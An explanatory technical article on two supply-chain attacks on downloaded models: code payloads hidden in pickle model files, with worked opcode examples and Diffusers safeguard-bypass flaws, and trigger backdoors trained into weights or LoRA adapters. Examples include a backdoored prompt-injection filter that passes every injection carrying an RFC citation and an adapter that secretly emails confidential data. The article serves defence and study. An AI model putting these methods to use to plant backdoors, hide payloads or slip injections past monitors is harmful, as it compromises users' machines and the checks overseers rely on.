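# Malicious Model Files and Backdoored Model Weights: Two Supply-Chain Attacks Under One Name

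## What a downloaded model contains and the two ways it can be poisoned

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. Most people who use an open model download it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download trained models. The largest hub is Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 models there in July 2024. A downloaded model is part of the software supply chain, the outside components that a product depends on, and anyone who tampers with a component can affect everyone who installs it.

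Attackers can tamper with a model in two ways. They can put code in the downloaded files, and the code runs on the user's machine. Or they can train the model to misbehave on a secret cue, in which case the files may contain only ordinary numbers. Security writing often uses "poisoned" and "backdoored" for both.

The repository LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, uploaded to Hugging Face on 27 March 2026, is an example of a model poisoned with code. It was presented as a version of Qwen2, a family of open language models, but its weights file was 10.2 kB, while such a model needs roughly 300 MB. The file held a single instruction to run a shell command that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Loading the model with the ordinary library call was enough to run the command. Ali and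 Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found the file by loading uploaded models in isolated virtual machines and recording the requests each one made to the operating system. By then it had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's own scanners had flagged it.

A model poisoned through training looks different to the person who downloads it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) built an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user applies on top of a base model to change its behaviour. The adapter turns a small Qwen model into a filter against prompt injection, the practice of planting instructions in text that a language model will read. The filter labels each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. It labelled 95.7% of 116 ordinary test prompts correctly, the same score as an adapter that Lelle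 trained on clean data. But when Lelle put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard, in front of the 60 test prompts that were injections, it labelled all 60 BENIGN. Lelle made the adapter for an experiment and nobody used it in an attack, but if a developer installed such a filter, any attacker who knew the phrase could get injections past it, and the standard accuracy test would not reveal this.

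### What a repository holds

A model on Hugging Face is a repository, a folder of files under version control. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights and the code that turns those weights into output, and notes that an attacker can tamper with either. A repository can contain both weights and code, and telling them apart takes a little care.

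The weights file is usually by far the largest item. It should contain only data, but whether it does depends on the file format. PyTorch, the library behind 93% of the models that Ali and Case scanned on three hubs in spring 2026, has long saved weights by default with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run code, as the next section explains. Hugging Face developed safetensors as an alternative that holds only a header and numbers. A PyTorch model can use either format, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says that the company's Transformers library, which loads models, uses the safetensors version when a repository offers one.

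Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 model file formats by whether a file could carry code. Pickle and four close relatives could, and so could four formats from TensorFlow and Keras, two other model-building libraries, under some conditions, such as when a model uses a type of layer that wraps an arbitrary Python function. They knew of no way to inject code into the remaining six, which include safetensors and GGUF (a single-file format for running language models locally). Such ratings can go out of date or overlook an option. Zhao and colleagues rated the array files of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, as safe, but Ali and Case found four malicious NumPy files on Hugging Face in 2026. NumPy uses pickle for arrays that contain general Python objects, provided that the loading call permits it.

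The configuration stored with the weights is data. It lists the number of layers, the vocabulary size, the activation function and other settings that the library needs to build the model. Some repositories also include Python files, which are ordinary programs, because a model with a new design does not fit the library's built-in classes. The Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, which is off by default. Hugging Face advises users to turn it on only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read.

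Conversational models also need a chat template, a small program that combines the messages of a conversation into the single text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes the template as a plain text string with conditions and loops, which Hugging Face's scanning pipeline treats as trusted configuration. Although the template is stored like a setting, the software that runs the model executes it each time it prepares a conversation. Attackers can exploit this without changing the weights or running a command on the host, so template attacks are hard to classify and need separate treatment.

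Adapters often have their own repositories. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is small: the one in Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) takes up 35 MB and adds 8.8 million numbers to a base model of about half a billion. An adapter saved as safetensors is data, but one saved as a pickle file can carry code, as any pickle file can. Ali and Case found a repository, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, with two files named to look like LoRA weights. When they loaded it, it started a shell, collected user account and system details, and sent them to outside servers. Users therefore can't tell from the word "adapter" on a download which of the two attacks to worry about.

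### File payloads and weight backdoors

A *file payload* is attacker code, carried in a model file or elsewhere in its repository, that runs on the user's machine. It has the privileges of the process that handles the model, so it can read any files, keys and passwords that process can read, and it can open network connections. The code can run even if there is no working model, as with the 10.2 kB file.

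A *weight backdoor* is a learned behaviour, stored only in the weights, that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Microsoft likens the backdoor to a conditional instruction, picked up in training, to do a certain thing on seeing a certain phrase. However, this instruction doesn't exist as code. The computer does the same kind of arithmetic with or without the trigger, and the malicious behaviour comes from the values of the weights.

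A trigger need not be a fixed phrase, and the attacker does not always have to deliver it. Red Hat reproduced a demonstration by originsec in which the adapter belongs to an assistant for a pharmaceutical laboratory. The trigger is confidential drug data, which the laboratory's own staff enter in their normal work. When asked to help write up an unpublished compound, the model sent the compound's measurements to an outside email address and then returned a normal-looking summary. When asked to email a colleague about a meeting, it sent only that email. The email tool in the demonstration only wrote to a local file. Someone testing this assistant with public questions would have seen nothing wrong.

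| | File payload | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack sits | In code: a pickle-type weights file, or the repository's own Python files | In the learned numbers of a model or adapter, whatever the file format |
| When it acts | Usually at load time, sometimes when the user first runs the model | At inference time (when the model answers an input), and only if the trigger is present |
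| What it harms | The host machine and everything the loading process can reach | The model's outputs, and any system or person that acts on them |
| What the attacker needs | A hub account, a format or setting that lets code run, and a user who loads the file | Control over training or over some training data, a user who deploys the model, and a trigger that will turn up in its input |
| What evidence it leaves | Code or references to functions inside the file; unexpected processes and connections on the host | No code; normal scores on ordinary tests; at most, statistical traces in the weights or in behaviour |
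| Whether deleting the model ends the harm | Not reliably: stolen data stays stolen, and the attacker may have installed lasting access | It stops the misbehaviour, if every merged copy goes too; past outputs and actions stand |

The row on timing separates the two attacks less cleanly than the usual description, in which payloads run on loading and backdoors act in use. Ali and Case confirmed 41 malicious models on Hugging Face in their main scan, and 22 of them acted during loading. The other 19 acted only when the model ran, in some cases because loading returned an object that triggered the code when first used. A file that loads safely can therefore still contain a file payload. A more reliable way to tell the attacks apart is by what does the harm, a program on the host or the model's own answer.

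Both attacks require few resources. A file payload needs no training and no knowledge of machine learning. Lelle's backdoor took 25 poisoned examples added to a training set of 546, and Red Hat trained its adapter in about six minutes on one consumer graphics card, using 270 examples, of which 130 were poisoned. In Lelle's account, the attacker cannot change the base model, whose published copies users can verify, and cannot insert text into a particular user's prompts. The trigger must therefore be something the attacker can send to the finished application by ordinary means or something its users will write anyway.

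Both attackers also have to persuade someone to download the model. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who distribute file payloads by using leaked access tokens to publish from reputable accounts, or by registering abandoned names that once belonged to respected organisations. The same tricks would work for distributing a backdoored model.

The two attacks leave a defender with very different evidence. Anyone can list the functions a pickle file refers to without running the file, and Hugging Face displays that list next to it. Someone who downloads Lelle's adapter can inspect all of its weights and the base model's weights, and can test any prompt, but without the training data or the trigger they do not know which prompt to test. Changing the file format does not help either, because copying a backdoored model's weights into a safetensors file would copy the backdoor too. *From AI-Generated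 Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that safetensors mitigates attacks through file loading but does nothing about malicious model behaviour.

Whether backdoored weights can do more than corrupt a model's outputs depends on what the deployer has connected to the model. A backdoored classifier can only give wrong labels. The pharmaceutical assistant could leak data because it had an email tool. Without any tools, the same weights could only have produced misleading text. A file payload doesn't need these connections because it acts through the operating system.

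Anyone who has loaded a malicious model file has to examine the machine as well as delete the model, because the attacker may have installed something that remains. Ali and Case sort the behaviour of malicious models into 195 patterns, 21 of which concern lasting access, such as altering system files so that the attacker's code survives a restart. None of the 41 models showed any of those 21 patterns, but fourteen made outbound connections of the sort that the two researchers class as remote control, and an attacker with a working reverse shell can install something permanent by hand. A poisoned adapter can be easier to remove. In Red Hat's test, once the serving software had unloaded the adapter, only the clean base model remained, with no new file on disk. But if a user has merged an adapter into the base model, deleting the adapter file leaves the merged copy unchanged. Removing the adapter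 also doesn't undo the leak if the assistant has already emailed the compound data.

### "Backdoor" and "poisoned"

In traditional security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system. JFrog, a software security company, uses the word in that sense in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, which describes a PyTorch file it found that opened a reverse shell when loaded. No one reported a hidden trigger in the file's weights. Zhao and colleagues likewise list "backdoor installation" among the aims of people who plant code in models, and Ali and Case have a behaviour class called "Backdoor / Persistence". Lelle and Microsoft instead use the word for a response that a model has learned. A reader who sees "backdoored model" in a headline cannot tell whether to check the computer or the model's answers.

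"Poisoned" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it first meant corrupting training data. Microsoft uses "model poisoning" only for behaviour embedded in the weights and treats code in model files as malware, whereas Zhao and colleagues call the planting of code "malicious code poisoning". OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely cited list of security risks for language-model applications, discusses malicious pickle files and trigger backdoors in the same paragraph, though it describes the pickle files as a risk beyond data poisoning. Even "weights" can mislead. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page uses the phrase "code contained within model weights", where "weights" evidently means the file, since a set of numbers contains no code.

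From here on, "backdoor" on its own means a weight backdoor, and access to a victim's computer is called a reverse shell or remote access. "Poisoned" describes training data to which someone has added harmful examples. Where a source uses "backdoor" or "poisoned" for code in a file, the term "file payload" appears alongside it. "Weights" means the numbers, and "weights file" means the file that stores them.

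## How a model file can run code when it is loaded

A pickle file is a short program. When someone saves a Python object with pickle, Python writes a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it. Deserialization, also called unpickling, carries out those instructions in order. The part of Python that does this, the unpickler, keeps values on a stack. Each new value goes on top, and later instructions take values off the top.

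Most instructions only add data to the stack. Hugging Face gives the example of a file that stores one sentence of text. Apart from some bookkeeping, it has two instructions. The first pushes the sentence onto the stack, and the second, STOP, ends the load and returns the item on top.

Pickle stores a function or class by name, without its code, according to the Python documentation for *pickle*, so the unpickler has to import it from the libraries on the user's machine. A class can also define a `__reduce__` method, which controls how Python rebuilds objects of that class. The method returns a function and its arguments, and the unpickler calls the function with those arguments during loading. PyTorch uses such calls to reconstruct tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights.

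### A harmless example

The function does not have to rebuild anything. Suppose that a programmer writes this class, whose `__reduce__` method returns Python's `print` function and a line of text:

```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello from the file",))
```

Saving a `Greeting` object produces the instructions below, leaving out a few that keep copies of values for later reuse.

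| Instruction | What the unpickler does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 3 | Notes which version of the pickle format the file uses | empty |
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Imports the `print` function and pushes it | `print` |
| BINUNICODE `Hello from the file` | Pushes the text | `print`, the text |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a one-item tuple, ready to serve as the function's arguments | `print`, (the text) |
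| REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls `print` with the text, and pushes the result | `None` |
| STOP | Ends the load and returns the top item | empty |

The message appears on the user's screen at the REDUCE step. The load then returns `None`, Python's empty value, because that is what `print` returns.

The file does not contain the name `Greeting`. When the author saved the object, Python ran the `__reduce__` method on that computer and stored only what the method returned. Loading the file therefore doesn't require a copy of the class, only the `print` function, which every Python installation has.

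To turn this into an attack, an attacker replaces `print` with the system function that runs shell commands, and the greeting with a shell command. Zhou (2024) showed nearly the same listing with these two changes in a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, using a command that creates an empty file called HACKED. The Python documentation has an even shorter version, a hand-written 35-byte pickle that runs a shell command to print "hello world". Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that attackers uploaded to Hugging Face, which use the same mechanism to download and start remote-access software.

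The pickle format stores functions by name, so an attacker cannot put a new function in a pickle file. But the file can import Python's built-in `exec` function, which runs text as Python code, and pass it a whole program as a string.

### Why the code runs first and the model may still work

The unpickler returns the model to the user's program only when it reaches the STOP opcode. By then it has made every call that comes before STOP, so a payload of this kind runs before the program can inspect any tensors.

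The unpickler does not check the whole file before it starts running instructions. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, Zanki, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, compares deserialization to an interpreter, which acts on each instruction as it reads it. If the payload comes early and the rest of the file is corrupt, the payload runs before the user sees an error, so a failed load is not evidence that the machine is safe.

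To avoid alerting the victim, an attacker can leave the real model in the file and insert an import and a call before the model's own instructions. The call's result stays at the bottom of the stack, where no later instruction uses it, and the STOP instruction returns only the top item, which is the model. Hugging Face demonstrates this with fickling, an open-source tool for reading and editing pickle files. The example starts with a file that holds the text "my friend needs to know this" and adds a call that prints a taunt. When Python loads the file, it prints the taunt and then returns the original text.

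Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, did the same to a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They placed a shell command, which lists the files in the current folder, before the instructions that rebuild the network. Those instructions are unchanged, so the network should classify digits exactly as before. Testing the model's accuracy would not expose the payload, unless the payload also altered the weights, as some hybrid attacks do.

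### What a reader can see without loading the file

Anyone can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Python's standard library includes a module for this, pickletools, which prints one instruction per line, much like the first column of the table above. Pickle has its own command for displaying a file, but that command loads the file to display it, so the Python documentation recommends pickletools for files from untrusted sources.

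The instructions that matter most to someone looking for a payload are GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL, which import a function or class, and REDUCE, which makes a call. GLOBAL contains the name of the item it imports, while STACK_GLOBAL, used in newer versions of the format, takes the name from the stack. A tool that lists imports must therefore track the text that earlier instructions have pushed onto the stack. Hugging Face builds the import lists on its hub by reading files this way.

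REDUCE is the usual way to make a call, but a file can also run code by importing a Python module, which runs the module's top-level code. Some classes also have a method, `__setstate__`, that the unpickler calls to restore an object's saved contents. Both methods work only if the code is already on the user's machine, and both leave the name of a module or class in the file.

Finding an import is much easier than judging whether it is malicious. Ordinary PyTorch files also import and call functions, and Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar* points out that GLOBAL and REDUCE have legitimate uses, such as saving custom objects. A model has no obvious need for `exec` or a shell command, so those names stand out. Other imports are harder to judge, and scanners go wrong in the rules they use for them. Even so, anyone inspecting the file has specific things to look for, each at a known position.

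### Restricting what the loader may import

The unpickler normally imports anything named in the file. Programmers can change this by replacing `find_class`, the method that looks up each name. The Python documentation includes a version that permits five simple built-in types, such as ranges and sets, and refuses everything else. This version stops with an error at the import in the 35-byte file, before it has a function to call.

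PyTorch offers a restricted unpickler of this kind for model files. Users get it by calling `torch.load`, the library's loading function, with the option `weights_only=True`, which became the default in version 2.6, released in early 2025. Some legitimate models need classes or functions that are not on the approved list, so their users have to approve the extra items or switch the protection off. If they switch it off to load a stranger's model, PyTorch uses the ordinary unpickler.

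PyTorch's documentation had presented `weights_only=True` as safe, but a security researcher showed that a file could still run commands with the option on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as published on 18 April 2025 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

Alexander Lent, who worked on the fix for the Fedora operating system, explained the cause on Red Hat Bugzilla, a public bug tracker. PyTorch still accepted files in an old format based on tar archives but had no safe way to load them, so it used the unsafe method whichever option the user had chosen. On this account, an attacker could use the old format to bypass the list of approved names. Since version 2.6.0, PyTorch has refused to load these files when the safe-loading option is on. That version was already out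 when the advisory appeared, so the people at risk were those who had not upgraded, including those who had turned on the option as a precaution.

A second flaw, made public in January 2026, was in the restricted unpickler itself. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the unpickler did not check that an instruction meant for dictionaries was applied only to dictionaries, or that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the archive. Either gap could let a file corrupt the program's memory, which might let an attacker run code. GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the problem and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of the end of January. Such an attack does not need to import any suspicious function, so a list of imports might not reveal it.

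Both flaws affect versions of PyTorch that users can replace, but they show that a restricted unpickler still interprets a stranger's instructions. Its safety depends on its developers having handled every instruction and every old format correctly.

### Safetensors: a file with nothing to execute

Safetensors avoids the problem by having no instructions. Hugging Face specifies a layout with three parts:

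1. The first 8 bytes hold one whole number, the length of the header.
2. The header follows, as text in JSON, a common format for structured data. For each tensor it gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions at which the tensor's data starts and ends.
3. The rest of the file is the data, one long run of bytes.

Suppose the header lists a tensor of type F16 (16-bit numbers) and shape 1 × 16 × 256. The tensor has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so it occupies 8,192 bytes. If it is the first tensor in the file, its start and end positions are 0 and 8,192. The loader reads those bytes and treats them as numbers in the stated shape.

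A safetensors loader never looks up a function by name, and the format has no equivalent of REDUCE. If an attacker wrote "os.system" in the header as a tensor's name, the loader would treat it only as a name. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code, and it lists a 100 MB limit on the header, which keeps a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. The software that reads safetensors files could in principle have a memory bug, but it has far less to interpret than an unpickler does, and its developers wrote it in Rust, a language designed to prevent such bugs. Hugging Face contributed the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026.

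Few good figures show how far safetensors has displaced pickle. Use of pickle was still pervasive among the major machine-learning frameworks in September 2025, according to *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a post from Trail of Bits, the security company that makes fickling. Ali and Case's figure of 93% for PyTorch in spring 2026 does not measure the shift, because it counts libraries and a PyTorch model may be in either format.

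To measure formats directly, Casey and colleagues collected the records of 555,755 Hugging Face repositories on 18 March 2024 and analysed the 4,023 with the most downloads. They report a 2% margin of error, but that figure assumes a random sample, and they chose the most popular repositories. Their results therefore can't be safely extended to less popular uploads, where a malicious file might be. They would also have dated quickly, since the hub had grown by about 35% when Zhao and colleagues made their count less than four months later.

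A user choosing one model can look at its list of files. If the repository has both a pickle file and a safetensors file, the risk depends on which one the user's software loads.

### Code that never touches pickle

Safetensors stores a model's tensors but not its architecture, which defines how those numbers combine to produce an output. The architecture has to come from the user's own library or, for a newer design, from code that the design's author supplies. The user runs the author's code whatever format the weights are in.

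Some formats store code in the model file. Keras's older HDF5 files, for example, can contain Lambda layers, which wrap arbitrary Python functions. A malicious function in one of these layers runs on the victim's machine. Casey and colleagues note that Keras versions above 2.13 require the loading program to define the function, though an attacker can supply a loading script that does so.

Researchers disagree about whether ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, belongs in this group. Casey and colleagues mark it as unsafe, while Zhao and colleagues rate it secure. Casey and colleagues' attack puts a command in the file's descriptive notes, and the command runs only if the victim also uses a script that extracts and executes it. An attacker who can get a victim to run a script hardly needs the model. Zhao and colleagues' rating therefore seems more useful for someone who only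 loads the file.

Datasets on a hub can also include code. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that Hugging Face's ordinary function for loading a dataset by default ran any loading script with the dataset's name.

For models, the `trust_remote_code` switch is supposed to block a repository's Python files by default. In 2026 researchers showed that it did not always do so in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library had about seven million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, trace all of the flaws to the order in which Diffusers carried out its steps.

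Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. The first read the repository's configuration and checked whether the model required custom code. If it did, and the user had not switched on `trust_remote_code`, the library stopped with an error. Otherwise it downloaded the files. The second stage read the configuration again, worked out which Python file to import, and imported it without repeating the check. Any custom code that the first stage missed but the second found would run without the user's consent.

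Zaban and Shani found two ways to bring this about:

- **A file name.** If the user had not asked for any custom code, the second stage turned Python's empty value into a file name and looked for `None.py`. The first stage did not look for that file. A repository that contained it could run code on loading and still return a working model, with no change to its configuration. This flaw, CVE-2026-44827, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.
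- **Timing.** The first stage fetched the configuration, checked it, and then downloaded the repository's files in a separate request. The gap between the two requests was about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests. An attacker who changed the repository in that gap could pass the check with a clean configuration and then deliver a malicious one. Hitting the gap for a particular victim is impractical. But the owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly, again and again, and catch a fraction of those downloading the model for the first time. This is CVE-2026-45804, with a score of 7.5.

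A GitHub user, Vancir, reported three more variants, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513. In one, the model came from one repository and its custom code from another, and the check searched the wrong repository. The other two involved models already saved in a local folder. Diffusers had nothing to download, so the check, which was part of the download function, never ran.

None of these attacks depends on pickle, so a repository with all its weights in safetensors could have used them. The `None.py` attack required only that the victim load the model in the ordinary way, whereas the variant with two repositories worked only if the victim had chosen to use the attacker's code file. Zaban and Shani demonstrated the flaws but describe no real-world attack that used them.

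They reported their two findings to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all the flaws by moving the check to the point where the library imports the code. Zaban and Shani date that release to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. The maintainers advised users who could not upgrade at once to search local copies of models for unexpected Python files, according to The Hacker News.

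Zaban and Shani found a related weakness in the Transformers library that affects users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. Even if a user had read the repository's code and judged it harmless, Transformers in some cases fetched the code file separately from the configuration and took the newest version, so an owner who swapped the file at the right moment could run code the user had never seen. The library prints a warning when this happens but runs the new file anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Users can protect themselves by specifying the exact revision of the code they reviewed.

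## How a hidden trigger is stored in the weights

The attacks in the previous section all make the victim's computer run the attacker's code. A weight backdoor, by contrast, consists only of numbers. These usually come from training, so a backdoor is easiest to understand by looking at the attacker's training objective.

### The attacker's training goal

Training adjusts a model's weights to make its loss small. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. An honest developer has a set of examples, each pairing an input x with a correct output y, and looks for weights that keep the average loss low. An attacker also wants the model to give a chosen output, t, whenever the trigger is present. Let θ stand for the weights, f(x; θ) for the model's output, ℓ for the loss, and T(x) for the input x after the attacker has inserted the trigger. The attacker's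 goal is then:

```
minimise over θ:   average ℓ( f(x; θ), y )  +  λ · average ℓ( f(T(x); θ), t )
```

The number λ sets the weight of triggered inputs relative to clean ones. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2026) states the same two aims, success on triggered inputs and unchanged performance on clean data.

The clean-input part of the formula hides the backdoor. Without it, a model that answered t to every input would satisfy the formula, but the first user would notice. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, defines the first as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor and the second as the model's performance on unaltered inputs. Lelle's prompt-injection filter had an attack success rate of 60 out of 60 and a clean accuracy of 95.7%.

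### Four routes to the same weights

An attacker can poison the training data by adding examples that pair triggered inputs with the output t. Ordinary training software then trains the backdoor into the weights. If there are n clean examples and m poisoned ones, the average loss over the mixture is proportional to the average loss on the clean examples plus m/n times the average loss on the poisoned ones. This is the attacker's formula with λ = m/n. In Lelle's experiment, λ was about 0.05.

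In the usual version of this attack, described in *TED-LaST* (2025), the attacker copies clean examples, inserts the trigger and changes the label to t. Someone reading the training data could notice the wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker doesn't change the labels, for instance by putting the trigger only in examples whose correct answer is already t. In both versions, the attacker doesn't have to run the training. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) calls data poisoning the most practical kind of backdoor attack because it needs control over only a small fraction of the data.

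An attacker can plant a trigger by fine-tuning a reputable model. They download the model, continue its training on a smaller dataset that includes poisoned examples, and upload the result. Because they run the training, they can also change the loss function, a method that *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, lists separately from poisoned data.

**Adapters.** The attacker trains only an adapter, with the same goal, and leaves the base model untouched.

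In **direct editing**, the attacker calculates a change to particular weights and applies it with little or no training. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) gives BadEdit as an example. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* mentions ROME, a technique for rewriting individual facts in a language model, and PoisonGPT, a model on Hugging Face whose makers changed its parameters directly to spread misinformation. Such a model may give the false answer to anyone who asks the ordinary question, so it does not always have a secret trigger.

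### A model with three weights

One example is a classifier that accepts or rejects applications. It reads three numbers from each application, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and accepts if the total is above zero. The weights on the first two numbers are 2 and −1. The third number comes from a field that is 0 in every normal application, and the attacker sets it to 1 as the trigger.

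Two files hold versions of this classifier that differ only in the third weight:

| | Clean file | Backdoored file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2, −1, 0.1 | 2, −1, 10 |
| Application (1, 3) without the trigger | 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, reject | 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, reject |
| Application (1, 3) with the trigger | 2 − 3 + 0.1 = −0.9, reject | 2 − 3 + 10 = 9, accept |

The two files score each application identically on any test set without the trigger, however large, because the third weight is always multiplied by zero.

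Training on clean data would not produce a third weight of 10. When the third number is always 0, the third weight has no effect on the loss, so training leaves it near its starting value, here 0.1. Suppose the training data also includes the triggered application (1, 3, 1) with the label "accept". Under the logistic loss, a standard choice for this kind of classifier, that example has a loss of about 1.24 when the third weight is 0.1 and about 0.0001 when it is 10, so training pushes the third weight up. Changing the first two weights could also fit the example, but that would raise the loss on clean applications, so those weights stay roughly the same.

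If the base model had the clean weights, the attacker could instead publish an adapter containing only the difference, (0, 0, 9.9), which the user's software would add to the base. The trigger does not get every application approved. One that scores −12 without the trigger scores −2 with it and stays rejected, so the attack success rate depends on which applications the attacker sends.

The size of a weight does not show whether it is harmful, although a suspicious reader might question the 10 in a file with only three weights. If the attacker set the third field to 100 instead of 1, the "clean" file would add 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the score and accept the application too. The harm depends on what inputs will reach the weight, which the file does not record.

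Real models are harder to read because a language model has no input field reserved for the trigger, and the learned response can spread over many weights. The backdoor may also respond to more than one exact phrase. Lelle trained an adapter on a single RFC reference, and the backdoor responded to any RFC reference.

### Why a file scanner has nothing to match

A file scanner checks a pickle file for suspicious imports and calls. If someone saved both toy classifiers as pickle files in the same way, the two files would be the same size and contain the same imports and calls, which rebuild a tensor of three numbers. The files would differ only in their data.

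As 32-bit numbers, the third weights are these four bytes each (in hexadecimal notation):

- 0.1 is `CD CC CC 3D`
- 10 is `00 00 20 41`

Searching for `00 00 20 41` would not reliably detect the backdoor, because those bytes store the number 10, which honest models may also contain. The attacker could also avoid the match by choosing 9.7 or 12, which would work just as well on the application in the table. Malware scanners can often look for a recognisable fragment of the attacker's program, but the backdoor has no such fragment because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

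A scanner could still recognise an exact copy of a known backdoored file by its cryptographic fingerprint, but a tiny change to one weight would defeat that check. Comparing the file with the original publisher's version would show that the weights differ, but this is also true of every legitimately fine-tuned model.

Verma and Patel write in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, that a benign and a malicious model may differ only in a subtle change to the weights, and that malicious logic does not appear as strings or functions. A file scanner therefore has nothing to find, but a backdoor detector can look for statistical patterns in the weights, and some detectors have had success with that. The article goes too far in calling such backdoors undetectable by static inspection, which means any examination of a model without running it.

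### Converting the file keeps the trigger

Converting a pickle file to safetensors leaves any file payload behind, because the converter copies only the tensors into the new file.

Converting the file does not remove the trigger. For the backdoored classifier, the new header would describe one tensor of three 32-bit numbers in bytes 0 to 12 of the data, and the data would still be the values 2, −1 and 10. A model's output depends only on its design, its weights and its input, so the converted model gives the same answer as the original to every input, including the triggered ones. This holds for any backdoor stored entirely in the weights.

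Some conversions also round the weights to save space, which engineers call quantisation. This is common when people prepare GGUF files to run on their own computers. Rounding changes the weights, so the argument above does not guarantee that a backdoor survives, though it still may. Rounding the toy weights to whole numbers turns 0.1 into 0 but leaves the 10 unchanged.

Conversion can be dangerous, because a converter that uses the ordinary unpickler runs any payload in the file while reading it. Trail of Bits (2023) reported in a security review of safetensors that its PyTorch conversion utility was vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the company used a malicious model to compromise the hub's conversion service. An attacker could then take over models that other people submitted for conversion and, posing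 as the service's bot, propose changes to any repository on the hub. It is therefore safer to convert a stranger's file on an isolated machine. A compromised converter could also alter the weights as it copied them, so the resulting safetensors file could contain a backdoor that the original lacked.

### What the cryptographic result proves

A file scanner does not examine the weights as numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that even a method that does could not find every weight backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

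Goldwasser and colleagues consider a client who hires an outside company to train a classifier and specifies the training algorithm. The dishonest company runs a different procedure, which produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer by changing the input slightly. In their example, a bank uses the classifier to decide on loans, and the company could sell applicants a service that adjusts a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

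The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has a black-box version, in which the algorithm can only send inputs to the classifier and see its answers, and a white-box version, in which it also sees every weight. The paper constructs a backdoor for each version.

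A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures with a public key, but nobody else can forge them. The attacker adds this check to an existing classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it gives its normal answer.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It works for any classifier. Someone without the secret key cannot find a single triggered input, even by reading the weights, and cannot make a new one after seeing many. But the guarantee that nobody can tell the classifier is backdoored covers only people who can query the model without seeing its weights. The checking procedure is part of the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in the weights, so someone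 who inspects them may be able to recognise it.

The white-box construction applies to a type of small network called a random-feature network. The network multiplies the input by a layer of random weights, adds a random shift to each result, takes cosines, and combines them in a trained output layer. Training never changes the random weights. In a network without a backdoor, they come from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

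The attacker picks a secret key, which is a list of numbers to add to an input. The attacker then draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that multiplying any row of weights by the key gives almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses its sign. For example, a cosine at 0.1 of a turn is about 0.81, and shifting it by 3.5 turns makes it about −0.81. When every cosine changes sign, so does their weighted sum, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

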